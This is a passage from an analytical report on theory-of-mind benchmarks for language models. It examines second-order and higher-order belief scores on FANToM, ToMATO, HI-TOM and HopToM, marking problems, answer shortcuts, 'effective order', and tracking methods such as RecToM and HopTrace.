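| GPT-4, June | 63.8 / 65.9 | 66.7 / 67.6 | 12.3 / 26.6 |
| GPT-4, October | 49.1 / 45.8 | 63.0 / 64.0 | 4.1 / 14.8 |

Mistral Instruct 7B, the other model in the comparison, also did better on second-order questions and scored no more than 0.1% on All. The second-order score was higher in 12 of the 14 comparisons, and about six points higher on average across all 14. The exceptions were InstructGPT and ChatGPT with step-by-step prompting.

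Adding a person shouldn't make a question easier. If models score higher when they have more to work out, they may be skipping the extra step, or the marking may be faulty.

There is evidence for both explanations. In FANToM's answer key, the outer person is almost always right about what the inner one believes, so a model can usually ignore David and still answer correctly. The marking problem is clearest in Falcon's results. With step-by-step prompting, Falcon scored 76.3% on second-order belief questions, the highest figure in that column and almost nine points above GPT-4's best. Yet it correctly listed the people who could answer the factual question only 12.9% of the time, and the people who knew a given fact only 5.9% of the time. It never got a complete set of questions right. A model that knew what David thought Kailey believed would have some idea of who had heard about the dog,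 so the unreliable marking of free answers explains Falcon's 76.3% better than belief tracking does.

Kim and colleagues note that the 2019 paper behind ToMi found the same second-order advantage in its stories. That result doesn't make the pattern more believable, because errors in ToMi's released answer key could have produced the advantage by themselves.

GPT-4 also scored about the same whether the outer person was Linda, whose dog it is (a cyclic question), or someone else, such as David (an acyclic question). The two scores were within about three points of each other in all four runs, and each type had the higher score in two of them. We would expect this if GPT-4 was mostly answering the question about Kailey. Some weaker models scored lower on acyclic questions, by as much as ten points for Mistral.

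### The same pattern in newer models

The most recent FANToM scores by order of belief come from *Mind the Perspective*, which tests a method called RecToM on four models from 2025 and 2026. Its sample has 181 first-order and 143 second-order belief questions.

| Model | First-order, step by step | Second-order, step by step | First-order, RecToM | Second-order, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.0% | 86.7% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
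| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% | 90.2% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.5% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.5% | 75.5% | 87.3% | 84.6% |

With ordinary step-by-step prompting, three of the four models still do better on second-order questions. Gemini 3 Flash's 13-point lead is too large for the choice of questions to explain in a sample of this size. These models also write much clearer answers than Falcon did, so marking errors are a less likely cause than they were in 2023.

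The wording of the questions may contribute to the difference in scores. "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" is nearly the same as the factual question about the dog's breed, and Kim and colleagues found signs that models often answer the belief question with the fact. "What does David think about Kailey's belief on the breed?" is more obviously about a belief, so a model might avoid that mistake without working out what David believes.

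RecToM makes the model build each person's view in turn. For the question about David and Kailey, the model starts with a list of everything that happened and keeps only what David could observe. It assumes that his beliefs about anything he missed stay the same. It then repeats the process for Kailey, starting from David's version of events instead of the full transcript. This turns the nested question into an ordinary one about the facts in the last version.

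This procedure should help most when the outer person is mistaken. If David left before Kailey came back and heard about the dog, starting from his version would correctly leave out what she learned. On FANToM, though, RecToM improved first-order scores more than second-order ones for three of the four models. Gemini 3 Flash gained 13.8 points on first-order questions and 1.4 on second-order ones. Qwen3.5 gained 14.4 and 0.7 points, and the 0.7 is equivalent to one question out of 143.

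GPT-5.4 was the exception. It scored 86.7% on second-order questions with step-by-step prompting and 99.3% with RecToM, a gain of 12.6 points. An older method, SimToM, achieved most of that gain, with a score of 95.8%. SimToM reduces the transcript to what a character observed and then asks the question, without building one person's view inside another's. Most of the errors that RecToM corrected were therefore probably about who had heard what.

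The same paper also reports results on HI-TOM, which uses stories instead of conversations. GPT-5.4 with step-by-step prompting scored 88.8% on first-order questions and 60.0% on second-order ones, and RecToM raised both scores to 100%. HI-TOM's rules about trust and its contradictory answers complicate the comparison, but the model clearly doesn't score higher on second-order questions in every benchmark.

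RecToM's improvement also requires many more tokens (word fragments). On FANToM, GPT-5.4 used about 8,700 per question with RecToM, compared with 900 for step-by-step prompting. The method relies on rules about what characters can observe, so its scores don't show how well the model would do without that help.

### Scores on ToMATO

In ToMATO, the correct answer to a second-order question, such as what A thinks B believes, is a thought that A wrote about B. If A has misread B, the misreading is the correct answer, and a model that considers only B's own thoughts will choose the wrong option. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows *ToMATO*'s results for questions about beliefs.

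| Respondent | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, false belief only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.2% | 68.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.7% | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Choosing the option with most words in common with the question | 40.8% | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| People | 87.5% | 87.5% | 84.4% |

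The test also includes questions about intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. All nine models did worse on second-order questions in all five categories. Llama 3.1 8B scored barely higher than the word-matching rule on second-order beliefs, so its score there is little evidence that it tracks beliefs.

Both people and GPT-4o mini did worse on ToMATO's second-order questions than on its first-order ones. Averaged over the five categories, people's score fell from 93.8% to 86.9%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 77.8% to 69.5%. GPT-4o mini was 16 points behind people on first-order questions, 17 points behind on second-order questions and 19 points behind on second-order false beliefs. The gap hardly widens, and the human averages come from only 160 answers each, so these results are weak evidence of a specific weakness in second-order reasoning. Some of the second-order questions are probably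 harder for everyone because the conversation gives few clues to what a character privately thought.

The averages hide some large differences between GPT-4o mini and people. On false beliefs about intentions, GPT-4o mini scored 47.4% and people 78.1%. On false beliefs about knowledge, the scores were 58.6% and 93.8%. On false beliefs about emotions, both scored about 72%.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the Llama models may have an advantage because one of them wrote the test.

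### All scores before 2026

All scores cover more models and a longer period than scores by order, and they show the largest improvement.

In June 2023, step-by-step prompting more than doubled GPT-4's All score, from 12.3% to 26.6%. GPT-4 improved most at listing who knew a given fact, from 36.4% to 63.6%. When Kim and colleagues tested the same named version again in October, its All score was 4.1%, or 14.8% with step-by-step prompting. They don't explain the fall. GPT-4's reported All score for 2023 therefore ranges from about 4% to 27%, depending on the month and the prompt.

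Longer transcripts lowered the scores further. On full conversations, GPT-4 in June scored 4.5% with the plain question and 15.4% with step-by-step prompting. The October figures for full conversations are the same with and without step-by-step prompting in every column, probably because of a copying error.

Kim and colleagues (2025) used 64 of the short conversations, with 1,086 questions of both orders. They also tried *thought-tracing*, in which a model follows the conversation from one character's point of view. At each step, the model writes four guesses about what the character is thinking, then gives more weight to those that fit what the character says or does next.

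| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Thought-tracing, then step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 40.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 11.3% | 17.0% |

Reasoning models did no better than GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting. DeepSeek R1 scored 37.9%. OpenAI's o1 had scores including 28.3% and 37.9%, depending on the version and how much reasoning the researchers allowed. The smaller o3-mini scored between 0% and 1.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason about mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to social reasoning.

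The sample is too small to support all of these conclusions. Most of the All scores are multiples of 1/53, so there were probably about 53 sets, each worth nearly two points. GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek R1 is one or two sets. The results for o3-mini are too low for chance to explain, but they could reflect formatting or the strictness of the All score as well as poor social reasoning.

In thought-tracing, as in RecToM, the most useful part was working out who had heard what. Removing the step in which the model notes what a character perceived lowered the All score by 17.0 points for GPT-4o and 20.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing the weighting of guesses made no difference for GPT-4o and lowered Gemini's score by 5.7 points.

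### The 2026 rerun

To save time and money, the 2026 rerun of FANToM tested more recent models on only 174 of the 870 question sets. Its author stratified the sample to keep the full test's proportions for whether someone had missed the information, how complex the beliefs were, and how long the conversation was. GPT-5.4 nano marked the answers.

GPT-5.5 had the highest All score, 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. With about 174 sets, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, so the rerun is weak evidence about which of the four is best. (No whole number of sets out of 174 gives exactly 67.4%, so one or two may have gone unscored.)

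The rerun compares these results with GPT-4's 12.3% in 2023, which overstates the improvement because models like GPT-5.5 can reason before they answer. GPT-4's step-by-step score of 26.6% is a fairer baseline. The new marking method may also have accepted correct answers that the old one rejected, and newer models could have seen FANToM, which has been public since 2023, in training. None of this is likely to account for a rise of 40 points. Models have become much better at answering all the questions about one piece of information consistently.

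All four models still scored below the human All score of 87.5%, which comes from students who answered fewer questions per set. The models did best at choosing between two statements about a belief. They did clearly worse than people at listing who could answer a question and who knew a fact; people scored 90.6% on each kind of list. GPT-5.5 must have scored at least 67.4% on each, because a set with a wrong list can't count towards All.

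The rerun's author suggests that people build one stable picture of a conversation and use it for every question, while models depend more on the question's format. This fits the human scores, which barely change between question types. But part of the gap would appear even if a model had a stable picture, because answering with a list gives it more chances to make a mistake than choosing between two statements.

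The results don't separate first- and second-order questions, although the author used belief complexity to choose the sample. Few of the answers that count toward an All score are to second-order questions. GPT-5.5 could have answered almost every second-order question correctly and lost its marks on list questions, or it could have missed second-order questions in many of the sets it failed.

### Latecomers and silent listeners

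Models made two kinds of mistake in the rerun. Some answers counted latecomers as knowing what they had missed, as Claude Opus 4.8's did with Nathaniel. Others left out people who heard the information but never confirmed it, as GPT-5.5's did with Cash.

The first mistake persists even when a method keeps track of each person's view. In *Mind the Perspective*, RecToM's remaining errors on FANToM include treating a character who heard only the end of a discussion as having heard all of it. Models also assumed that a latecomer knew about earlier remarks when the later ones were related. It would be reasonable to think Kailey had learned the dog's breed if she returned while the others were discussing how to brush a golden retriever's coat, but not if they were discussing only dog food.

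The second mistake, leaving people out, may be a side effect of more careful reasoning. In 2023, step-by-step prompting made most models leave people out more often, and in the rerun GPT-5.5 and the other models had a fairly persistent tendency to make this mistake.

The two mistakes have different effects on belief questions. If a model wrongly counts Kailey among those who heard about the dog, it will get the first-order question about her wrong, and probably also the second-order question about what David thinks she believes. A model that credits too few people with knowledge will get both right, because Kailey doesn't know about the dog. It loses marks only when it leaves David or Sally off the list. The second mistake could therefore explain some of the difference between the models' belief scores and their list scores.

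### Giving the model a record of who heard what

Yi and colleagues tested how much models improve when a program keeps track of events for them. In their method, PDDL-MIND, a model translates the conversation into a formal list of actions, such as people arriving, leaving and speaking. The program then goes through the list, rejects any action that isn't possible at that point, and records who was present and what each person heard. The model answers the questions using this record.

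The improvement was large for all three models tested. These scores are averages over questions and mix the two orders, so they aren't comparable with All scores.

| Model | Step by step | PDDL-MIND |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.5% | 79.3% |

Yi and colleagues also report that GPT-4o scored 80.0% with PDDL-MIND and 74.7% when given the translated actions without the program's checked record. Much of the benefit therefore came from turning the conversation into a clear sequence of events. They conclude that tests like FANToM mostly measure how well models read and track events, and that reasoning about beliefs accounts for less of the difficulty.

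All the second-order questions are belief questions, so the change in belief scores matters most here. Yi and colleagues don't report it, but we can estimate it if the three question types (belief, who can answer, who knows) count equally in the average. GPT-4o's scores on the other two types rose from about 26% and 27% to 77% and 73%, which would mean its belief score rose only from about 83% to 86%. The same calculation gives belief gains of about 20 points for Kimi K2 and 23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's overall gain of 33 points could therefore include almost no improvement on second-order questions, even though the record helped it a great deal on the other two types.

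### Totals that can't be separated

Another 2026 study, *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues), could have compared scores by order but published only the total. It tested an assistant that guesses what a user really wants to know, then uses software tools to look up hidden information. The test used GPT-4o mini and 400 FANToM questions. Eighty were belief questions, divided evenly between first- and second-order and between information the person had missed and information they had heard.

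Without tools, GPT-4o mini answered 54 of the 80 belief questions correctly (67.5%), so its score on the second-order questions alone could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. With the assistant's tools, it scored 66.2% overall. Li and colleagues reasonably attribute the lack of improvement to the model already having the whole transcript, which left nothing to look up. Even if they published scores for the four groups separately, each group would contain only 20 questions, so a single answer would change its score by five percentage points.

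Sometimes it isn't clear what the total measures. *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on generated stories about conflicting beliefs scored 76.0% on FANToM. It compares this with 0.2% for a model from the ExploreToM paper and gives the difference as 378 percentage points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A score of 0.2% is typical of a weak model on All, while 76.0% looks like an average over questions. The paper's table also gives 66.0% for a Llama 3.1 8B model without the special training. If the 66.0% and 76.0% scores were measured in the same way, the training added about ten points, but there is no way to tell how many of them came from second-order questions.

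No published FANToM or ToMATO scores cover models released since September 2026. The latest scores by belief order are for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and the latest "All" scores are from the rerun.

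## Checking that a third-order question needs third-order reasoning

Two research groups tested GPT-4 on questions of third order and above in 2023 and 2024, with opposite results. GPT-4 did poorly on HI-TOM, in a study by He and colleagues, but about as well as adults on handwritten stories by Street and colleagues. Both groups labelled a question's order by counting the mental states it names. When a later study by You and colleagues instead counted the separate events each question depends on, few third-order questions in either test depended on three events. Neither result therefore shows how well GPT-4 can keep three people's beliefs apart.

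### Two results for GPT-4

In June 2023, GPT-4 answered 59% of HI-TOM's questions correctly. Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model, came second of the four models tested, with 46%. Each question has 15 options, so guessing would score about 6.7%, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. Joint accuracy, which also requires correct answers to the story's lower-order questions, fell from nearly 100% on zeroth-order questions to nearly 0% on fourth-order questions. GPT-4's ordinary accuracy on fourth-order questions was still above 20%, about three times the guessing rate.

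GPT-4 also gave the same answer to the third-order question as to the first-order question 64.6% of the time, although the correct answers matched only 20.9% of the time. In one reply, it had to work out where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks a carrot is, but it named the box where Jack himself last saw the carrot. He et al. count this as skipping the required steps.

Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as workplace competition and marital infidelity. Each story has ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. They count the respondent as one level, so their level 4 is third-order in this report.

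| Published level | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Street and colleagues scored people by the majority answer to each statement, not by the accuracy of a typical adult. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the majority answers would score 100%. GPT-4 therefore matched the score of a majority vote, which is usually harder than matching one person's.

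The test is small, though. Each level has 14 statements, and GPT-4 and the crowd each judged four versions of every statement, making 56 judgements. At level 6, GPT-4 got 52 right and the crowd 46. The paper's claim that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at level 6 is based on this difference, but its statistical test found that the difference was not significant.

The true-or-false format also makes scores look high. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" to every statement and scored 50%. GPT-4 scored 73% at level 4, which is the expected score for a respondent who knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest.

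### Newer scores on HI-TOM

Models have improved on HI-TOM since 2023. *Mind the Perspective* gives these scores for step-by-step prompting, with 80 questions at each order.

| Model | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 65.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% |

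GPT-5.4 scored higher as the chains got longer. With so few questions, the rise could be chance, but we would expect the score to fall clearly if each added person required another step of reasoning.

With RecToM, the method that builds each person's view in turn, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 scored 100% at every order on 400 selected questions. HI-TOM's contradictory answers prevent a consistent respondent from matching more than 77% of the full fourth-order key, so the selection must have left out nearly all the wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash with RecToM scored 98.5% on the 400 questions, but 67.5% when You and colleagues ran their own version of the method on HI-TOM. The selection probably explains much of that difference too.

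An experiment's settings can matter as much. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer reasoning makes models worse at HI-TOM. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 54.9%, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 69.4%.

Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens where they could. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so many may have been cut off before reaching an answer. Removing the 15 options raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer searching the options for one it can justify, but shorter replies would also help under a length limit.

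### Counting the events behind a question

*Effective order* is a property of the question and its story, so a tester can work it out before any model answers. You and colleagues define it as follows:

1. List, in order, the events that could change what somebody believes about the fact in question.
2. Take the first person in the belief chain, then the first two, then the first three, and so on.
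3. For each of these parts, find the latest event that settles it. For the first person alone, this is the last event that set that person's own belief. For the first two, it is the last relevant event that the first person believes the second one knows about. Longer parts follow the same pattern.
4. Count the distinct events.

For a chain of *k* people, let *s*ⱼ be the event that settles the first *j* of them. The effective order is:

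*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

The bars mean the number of different events in the set. A question has *full effective order* if *r* = *k*.

Two events matter in the rehearsal conversation from the first section. In event 1, all four friends agree on the library. In event 2, after Ann has left, Carla and Dev change the location to the gym while Ben secretly listens.

The question "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Dev believes the rehearsal is?" has an effective order of 1. Ann, Ben and Dev were all present for event 1, when the friends agreed on the library. That event therefore determines where Ann thinks the rehearsal is, where she thinks Ben expects it to be, and where she thinks Ben thinks Dev expects it to be. Anyone who remembers the agreement can answer without thinking about the three people separately.

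The question about Carla, Ben and Dev has an effective order of 2. Event 2 determines where Carla thinks the rehearsal is, but she doesn't know Ben overheard, so event 1 determines both where she thinks Ben thinks it is and where she thinks Ben thinks Dev thinks it is.

An effective order of 3 needs another event. Consider a new version of the story:

1. Carla, Ben and Dev agree on the library. Dev leaves.
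2. Carla tells Ben that the rehearsal has moved to the gym. Ben leaves.
3. Carla reads an email that moves it to the hall.

Now a different event settles each part of the chain from Carla to Ben to Dev.

| Part of the chain | Ann, Ben, Dev (original story) | Carla, Ben, Dev (original story) | Carla, Ben, Dev (new story) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Event 1: library | Event 2: gym | Event 3: hall |
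| First two | Event 1: library | Event 1: library | Event 2: gym |
| All three | Event 1: library | Event 1: library | Event 1: library |
| Effective order | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### What the audit found

You et al. calculated effective order for three tests with program-generated stories. They used the programs' records of what happened, so errors in the answer keys don't affect the results. The table covers only the highest-order questions in each test.

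| Test | Order | Questions | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM (location questions) | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| HI-TOM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Of HI-TOM's 120 third-order questions, 50 depend on one event, 59 on two and only 11 (9.2%) on three. Nine of those 11 come from the 45 stories in which characters make claims about the object. The claims add events that a story about people leaving a room usually lacks.

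You et al. identify three reasons why adding a person to a chain may not add an event. The first is that the new person shares an event with someone already in the chain, as Dev shares the library agreement with Ann and Ben. This accounts for 54% of such cases in HI-TOM.

The second is that somebody misses part of the conversation, but nothing relevant happens while they are away. If Carla and Dev had discussed only biscuits while Ben made the tea, the remarks he missed would not have affected where anyone thinks the rehearsal is. These gaps make up 33% of the cases in HI-TOM and 94% in ExploreToM, where a tester could easily mistake a character's absence for a difference in belief.

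The remaining 13% in HI-TOM occur when one statement settles several beliefs at once. For example, if Ben tells Carla, "Dev thinks it's in the gym," she learns what Ben thinks Dev believes without having to infer it.

Some third-order questions can also be answered correctly with a shortcut. At third order, 79.2% of HI-TOM's answers match either the answer for a shorter part of the chain or the object's final location. The figure rises to 85.0% at fourth order, partly because a longer chain has more shorter parts to match. A respondent relying on shortcuts shouldn't expect to score this high, because they would also need to choose the right shortcut. He and colleagues measured a much lower match with first-order answers, 20.9%, because their first-order question asks about the innermost person, while the audit's shorter parts start with the outermost.

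The stories by Street and colleagues have no program records, so You and colleagues used a language model to identify the events, which makes the results less certain. The mean effective order rose from 1.00 at level 2 to only 1.50 at level 4 and 2.00 at level 6. No statement at level 4 or above had full effective order. Statements at the top two levels also have only three or four nested mental states, because the published count includes mental states mentioned side by side. For example, "Ann knows the time and wants to leave" mentions two mental states, but neither is inside the other. GPT-4's 93% at level 6 is therefore not a score for fifth-order reasoning.

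The audit changes how to interpret both GPT-4 results. When questions have a low effective order, a high score is weaker evidence of higher-order reasoning than it appears, and a low score, though still a failure, doesn't show that the chain of beliefs was too deep for the model.

### HopToM: a test with full effective order

You et al. built their own test, HopToM, from 100 interactions, each presented as both a prose story and a script. They designed ten basic plots and made ten variants of each by changing the names, settings, objects and wording.

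Each text has five questions with full effective order, one at each order from first to fifth. It also has four control questions, one at each order from second to fifth, which simpler reasoning may be enough to answer. Most controls depend on fewer events than the chain has people. In the others, every part of the chain has its own event, but a simpler question has the same answer. The test has 1,000 full-order questions and 800 controls. Models write answers instead of choosing from a list.

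These are the scores on the full-order questions when models answer directly, without extended thinking.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
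| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The average score hardly changes between second and third order. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did better at third order, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse. These differences may come more from the plots than from the number of people in the chain. The 200 questions at each order are versions of only ten, so one confusing plot affects 20 questions.

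With extended thinking, the same four models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, much higher than their scores in the table. The models had to answer straight away for those scores, so the table underestimates what they can work out when they reason.

The answer format matters even more for one model. On the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 35.2% of the full-order questions correctly in its own words, but 89.2% when it could choose from seven options, where guessing would score 14%. You et al. suggest that options provide cues and let models eliminate wrong answers. The wrong options can include what is actually true in the story and the answers to shorter parts of the chain, so eliminating them would still require a good grasp of the story. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, from 55.4% without options to 55.6% with them. We can't tell from the open-ended scores which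 of these two models is better at following beliefs.

### Scripts, controls and people

The published results don't compare stories with scripts directly, but we can estimate the difference. One table gives each model's combined score over both formats, and another gives its score on stories alone. Since each format has 500 full-order questions, the script score is twice the combined score minus the story score.

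| Model | Prose stories | Scripts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.2% | 33.8% |

Turning a story into a scripted conversation with stage directions didn't make the questions noticeably harder. A plain transcript without stage directions could still be harder.

If models were relying on shortcuts, they should do better on the controls, and they did, but not by much. From second to fifth order, GPT-6 Sol averaged 47% on full-order questions and 55.5% on controls. The other three models averaged 27% to 28% on full-order questions and 32.5% to 38.8% on controls. The comparison is rough because the full-order figures include scripts, while the control figures cover only prose stories. Even so, three of the four models got more than 60% of the controls wrong, so much of the difficulty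 must come from something other than the number of separate events.

You et al. tested 20 people, who answered questions about three of the stories from memory. They gave 60 answers for each kind of question at each order.

| Order | Full-order questions | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58.3% | None |
| Second | 31.7% | 76.7% |
| Third | 58.3% | 55% |
| Fourth | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| Fifth | 11.7% | 12% |

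(The third- and fifth-order control scores are calculated from the overall averages.)

People did far better on the control questions at second and fourth order, as we would expect if simpler reasoning helped them, but at third order there was almost no difference. They also did much better on third-order full-order questions than on second-order ones. Each figure comes from only three questions, so the particular questions probably matter more than the order. People were often unaware of their mistakes, rating their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.1 for right ones.

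### Evidence from the wrong paragraph

To see how models go wrong, You and colleagues examined two models whose internal workings can be inspected, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter part of the chain of beliefs. The equivalent mistake on a third-order question, such as where Carla thinks Ben thinks Dev believes the rehearsal is, would be to name the room where Carla thinks Ben believes it is.

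That could be coincidence, so they blocked each model from using one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less likely its original answer became. When the model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph that determines the answer for the full chain made its answer more than 100,000 times less likely on average. When it had given the answer for a shorter part of the chain, blocking the same paragraph made almost no difference. In these cases, blocking the paragraph that determines the answer for the shorter part had the largest effect 81% of the time for Gemma and 90% for Qwen.

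This is stronger evidence than a list of wrong answers because it shows that the models based these answers on the event for a shorter chain, instead of finding the right event and misreading it. The experiment doesn't cover the larger models, which may make different mistakes.

### Recording who saw what before answering

If models pick the wrong event, letting a program choose the event should help. In HopTrace, a method by You and colleagues, a language model reads the story once and records, for each event, who learned what, who knew that others had learned it, and who was wrongly thought to have learned it. A program then searches these records separately for each part of the belief chain and gives the answer.

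The table shows average scores for the same four models on the full-order questions about the prose stories. The other methods are step-by-step prompting, RecToM and TimeToM, which searches for the periods that people in the chain experienced together.

| Method | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
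| RecToM | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HopTrace | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

HopTrace scored no higher than TimeToM on second-order questions, but it beat the best alternative by 23 points on third-order questions. It also used far fewer tokens, about 4,200 per story to answer all nine questions, while RecToM used about 165,000 to answer five.

When You and colleagues reduced the record to a plain list of who knew about each event, the average score on all the questions about the prose stories fell by 23.5 points. A plain list leaves out one-sided knowledge, such as Ben's knowledge of what Carla heard.

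They also had the models apply the program's rules themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, while the other two models did much worse. For the two stronger models, writing a good record is harder than following a chain through one. On the 90 questions from the original versions of the ten plots, the program scored 73.1% with records written by models and 100% with correct ones.

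However, the program uses the same rules that You and colleagues used to define the correct answers, so the 100% score shows only that the answer key follows those rules consistently.

HopTrace scored between 81.9% and 87.6% on HI-TOM, which has different rules. The higher figure is close to 88.5%, the highest possible score for a respondent who always gives the same answer to both copies of a question.

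### What effective order doesn't measure

The effective order of a question depends on the rules for deciding what people believe, so changing a rule about trust can change the order even when the story stays the same. An example is the question of where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is in the HI-TOM story. If he expects her to believe his claim, his own move of the pear determines where he thinks it is, and his claim determines where he thinks she thinks it is, so the effective order is 2. If he doesn't, the move determines both, and the effective order is 1.

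Full effective order also doesn't guarantee that a respondent needs to follow the whole chain of beliefs. In the new rehearsal story, the question about Carla, Ben and Dev depends on three events, and its answer is the library. But Dev himself still expects the library, so a respondent can ignore Carla and Ben, answer the first-order question about Dev, and be right.

Gemma and Qwen scored much higher when a simpler question had the same answer, even among questions of full effective order. Among HopToM's questions of this kind from second order upward, You and colleagues separated those whose answer is also the real state of affairs, the answer to a shorter part of the chain, or the outermost or innermost person's own belief. Gemma answered 64% of these correctly and Qwen 56%, but both scored 10% on the rest.

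Two changes remove the shortcut from the rehearsal story. After Ben leaves, Dev comes back and Carla reads him the email about the hall. Later, without telling Carla, Dev texts Ben that the rehearsal is in the hall.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where do Carla, Ben and Dev each think the rehearsal is? | Hall |
| Where does Carla think Dev believes it is? | Hall |
| Where does Ben think Dev believes it is? | Hall |
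| Where does Carla think Ben believes it is? | Gym |
| Where does Carla think Ben thinks Dev believes it is? | Library |

The effective order is still 3, but leaving one or more of Carla, Ben and Dev out of the question now changes the answer. A respondent who does so will get it wrong.

One shortcut remains, which is to name the first room mentioned, the library. HopToM has a similar weakness. In its full-order questions, each longer part of the chain is settled by an earlier event in the story. The answer to a fifth-order question therefore tends to come from near the beginning, and a model could sometimes find it by naming an early location. You and colleagues suggest that this may be why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. They added unrelated changes to make the pattern less regular, but future tests could also vary the order of the events.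 The rehearsal story would be better if someone first suggested another room and the others rejected it.

Low human scores make failures on HopToM harder to interpret, because a model that fails deeply nested questions may have the same limit as people. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 16% of the fourth-order questions correctly when it had to answer directly, while people scored 6.7%. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, also found that adults did much worse on deeply nested questions once shortcuts no longer worked.

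The comparison isn't fair to people, though, because the models had the story in front of them, while the participants had to remember three stories in which characters learn things at different times. The participants' mistakes could come from forgetting, from the difficulty of the reasoning or from disagreement with the answer key. Letting people reread the stories and explain their answers would help separate these causes.

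## Control questions that expose shortcuts

Suppose a model correctly answers "the library" when asked where Carla thinks Ben believes the rehearsal is. It may have worked out what Carla noticed, or it may name the old room whenever somebody has been away. HopToM's controls test whether a question gets easier when it needs less reasoning. To catch a particular shortcut, a tester needs questions where that shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

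### One question, three conversations

The most direct control keeps the question and changes who noticed what. Here are three versions of the rehearsal conversation:

1. Ben overhears the change to the gym, and Carla doesn't realise. This is the original.
2. Carla sees Ben at the kitchen door as she mentions the gym.
3. The kitchen door is shut, and Ben hears nothing. Carla calls, "Did you get that, Ben?" He thinks she means the tea order and calls back, "Yes."

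The question each time is where Carla thinks Ben believes the rehearsal is.

| Respondent | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks both people's beliefs | Library (right) | Gym (right) | Gym (right) |
| Always names the old room | Library (right) | Library (wrong) | Library (wrong) |
| Always names the real room | Gym (wrong) | Gym (right) | Gym (right) |
| Ignores Carla and gives Ben's belief | Gym (wrong) | Gym (right) | Library (wrong) |

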